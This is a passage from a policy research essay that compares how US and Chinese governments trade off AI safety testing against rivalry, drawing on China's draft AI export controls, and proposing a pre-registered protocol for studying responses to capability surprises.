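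Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions in China's draft export list of 16 October concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that some companies have had to register transfers in advance since the day the draft was published, but the draft leaves out some digital services. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports an exemption for technology that is already public through open-source releases.

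China may be proposing export controls to deny useful technology to a rival, as the pressure explanation suggests, or to give its security agencies more control, as its regime might suggest. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek and Alibaba could still expand abroad, so the list may be a compromise between control and growth.

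The United States had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models four months earlier. China's list could therefore be an example of states copying a leading rival, as Waltz claims they do. But export controls affect who can use a technology, not how carefully its developers test it. Neither measure is evidence about risk-taking unless the government that adopted it also changed its rules for releases at home.

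### What each explanation predicts

Pressure can make governments take more risks under both the override claim and a lasting regime effect. The two differ on whether the gap in risk-taking between regimes persists under that pressure.

| Evidence | If strong pressure overrides regime | If the regime gap persists under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A new surprise | Whichever state falls behind ends up taking about the same level of risk | A gap remains when researchers compare a surprised United States with a surprised China |
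| An easing of the race | Both states take fewer risks, and a gap between them appears | Both states may take fewer risks, but much the same gap remains |
| A change of government under steady, strong pressure | New limits on the leader make little difference | Risk-taking changes when the limits on the leader change |
| Less exposed democracies and autocracies | They differ from each other, although the leading states do not | They differ from each other, and so do the leading states |
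| Internal records | Officials drop their objections when a rival advances, whoever can punish the leader | Objections succeed more often where somebody can punish the leader |

The table's predictions are for the case where pressure raises risk-taking. If pressure instead makes governments pause, as can happen in the model of Roussel and colleagues, risk levels would move the other way, but the predictions about the gap would stay the same.

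These kinds of evidence differ in how well they would separate the explanations and how easily researchers could get them. In this ranking, 1 is best:

| Evidence | Separates the explanations | Availability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed limits on a leader under steady pressure | 1 | 4 | An ordinary election changes the leader but not the limits |
| Internal records from both governments | 2 | 5 | Chinese records are closed, and American ones are incomplete |
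| New surprises | 3 | 2 | They also change beliefs about how dangerous AI is |
| An easing of the race | 4 | 3 | Governments may agree to it because they have already become more careful |
| Less exposed states | 5 | 1 | Few of them build leading models, and they face less pressure |

The best evidence would come from a change in the limits on a leader, because the rival would stay the same. This could happen if Congress took control of AI releases from the president, or if the Chinese party leadership regained the power to overrule Xi. Researchers can't arrange either change, and either might follow a crisis over AI.

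Internal records could show why officials gave up a safeguard, but researchers may have to wait decades for them. Even current American policy is partly hidden. In September 2026 a group of organizations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules.

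States under less pressure are the easiest to study now. Researchers could compare Britain, Canada and Japan with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, using outcomes such as safety rules for AI in public services. This comparison can help show whether there is a regime gap when pressure is low, but not whether the gap survives when a country thinks its rival is about to overtake it.

New surprises are therefore the best place to begin, although they won't give a quick statistical answer. Suppose the United States would shorten its safety tests after 40% of surprises and China after 70%. Researchers would need about 42 surprises per country to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It is more realistic to combine weaker evidence from each surprise. If five independent surprises each produced a result twice as likely under one explanation as under the other, even odds would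 become 32 to 1 in favor of the first.

A Chinese model as capable as Mythos would also let researchers compare how each government treated its first domestic model with the same dangerous ability. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that such a model would appear before the end of the year. Three of ChinaTalk's four contributors gave a 45% to 65% chance that China would first limit it to ministries and trusted companies. The fourth thought the government would most likely keep it secret, in which case outsiders might not know there was anything to compare. Race position would still differ between the two cases, because China would reach that ability second.

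### A protocol for the next surprise

Researchers could register the following plan now, before they know which country will be surprised:

1. Count an event as a surprise only if a developer in one country publicly demonstrates an important ability that nobody in the other has shown, and earlier forecasts gave it less than a 20% chance of happening that month. A panel should decide this within a week, before seeing how the governments respond.

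2. Collect forecasts every month from specialists in both countries, and record leaks and official warnings. After the event, ask the specialists separately how much it changed the race and how much it changed their view of the danger. A cheaper way to train existing models, for example, might change the first much more than the second.

3. Make testing time the main outcome, measured for the three strongest new models from each country. End the count at the first release to anybody other than the developer, the government and official testers. Treat the other four outcomes as secondary.

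4. Keep a monthly list of rules and agreements that each government is already preparing, with copies of the drafts. When one of them appears after the surprise, count only the changes made since the last copy.

5. Use the previous 12 months as the baseline. Follow releases for 60 days and rules for a year, but stop if there is another surprise, a new leader or an agreement between the two countries. Report the results for the shorter period even if they are inconclusive.

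6. Name the less exposed comparison states in advance, and note which of them depend on American or Chinese models. Exclude any state whose own companies made the breakthrough.

7. Give the measurement of regime, pressure and risk-taking to separate teams. The team that rates the limits on each leader should finish before the surprise, and the team that rates safety measures should work from translated texts without country names wherever possible.

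8. Decide what gap is small enough to ignore, such as seven days of testing time, and wait until both countries have been surprised before using that limit to test the override claim. Also write down how likely each possible result is under each explanation, so that a single surprise can still change the odds.

9. Save official web pages in both countries every week, because governments sometimes remove them. Publish the data and every planned result, including those that show no effect.
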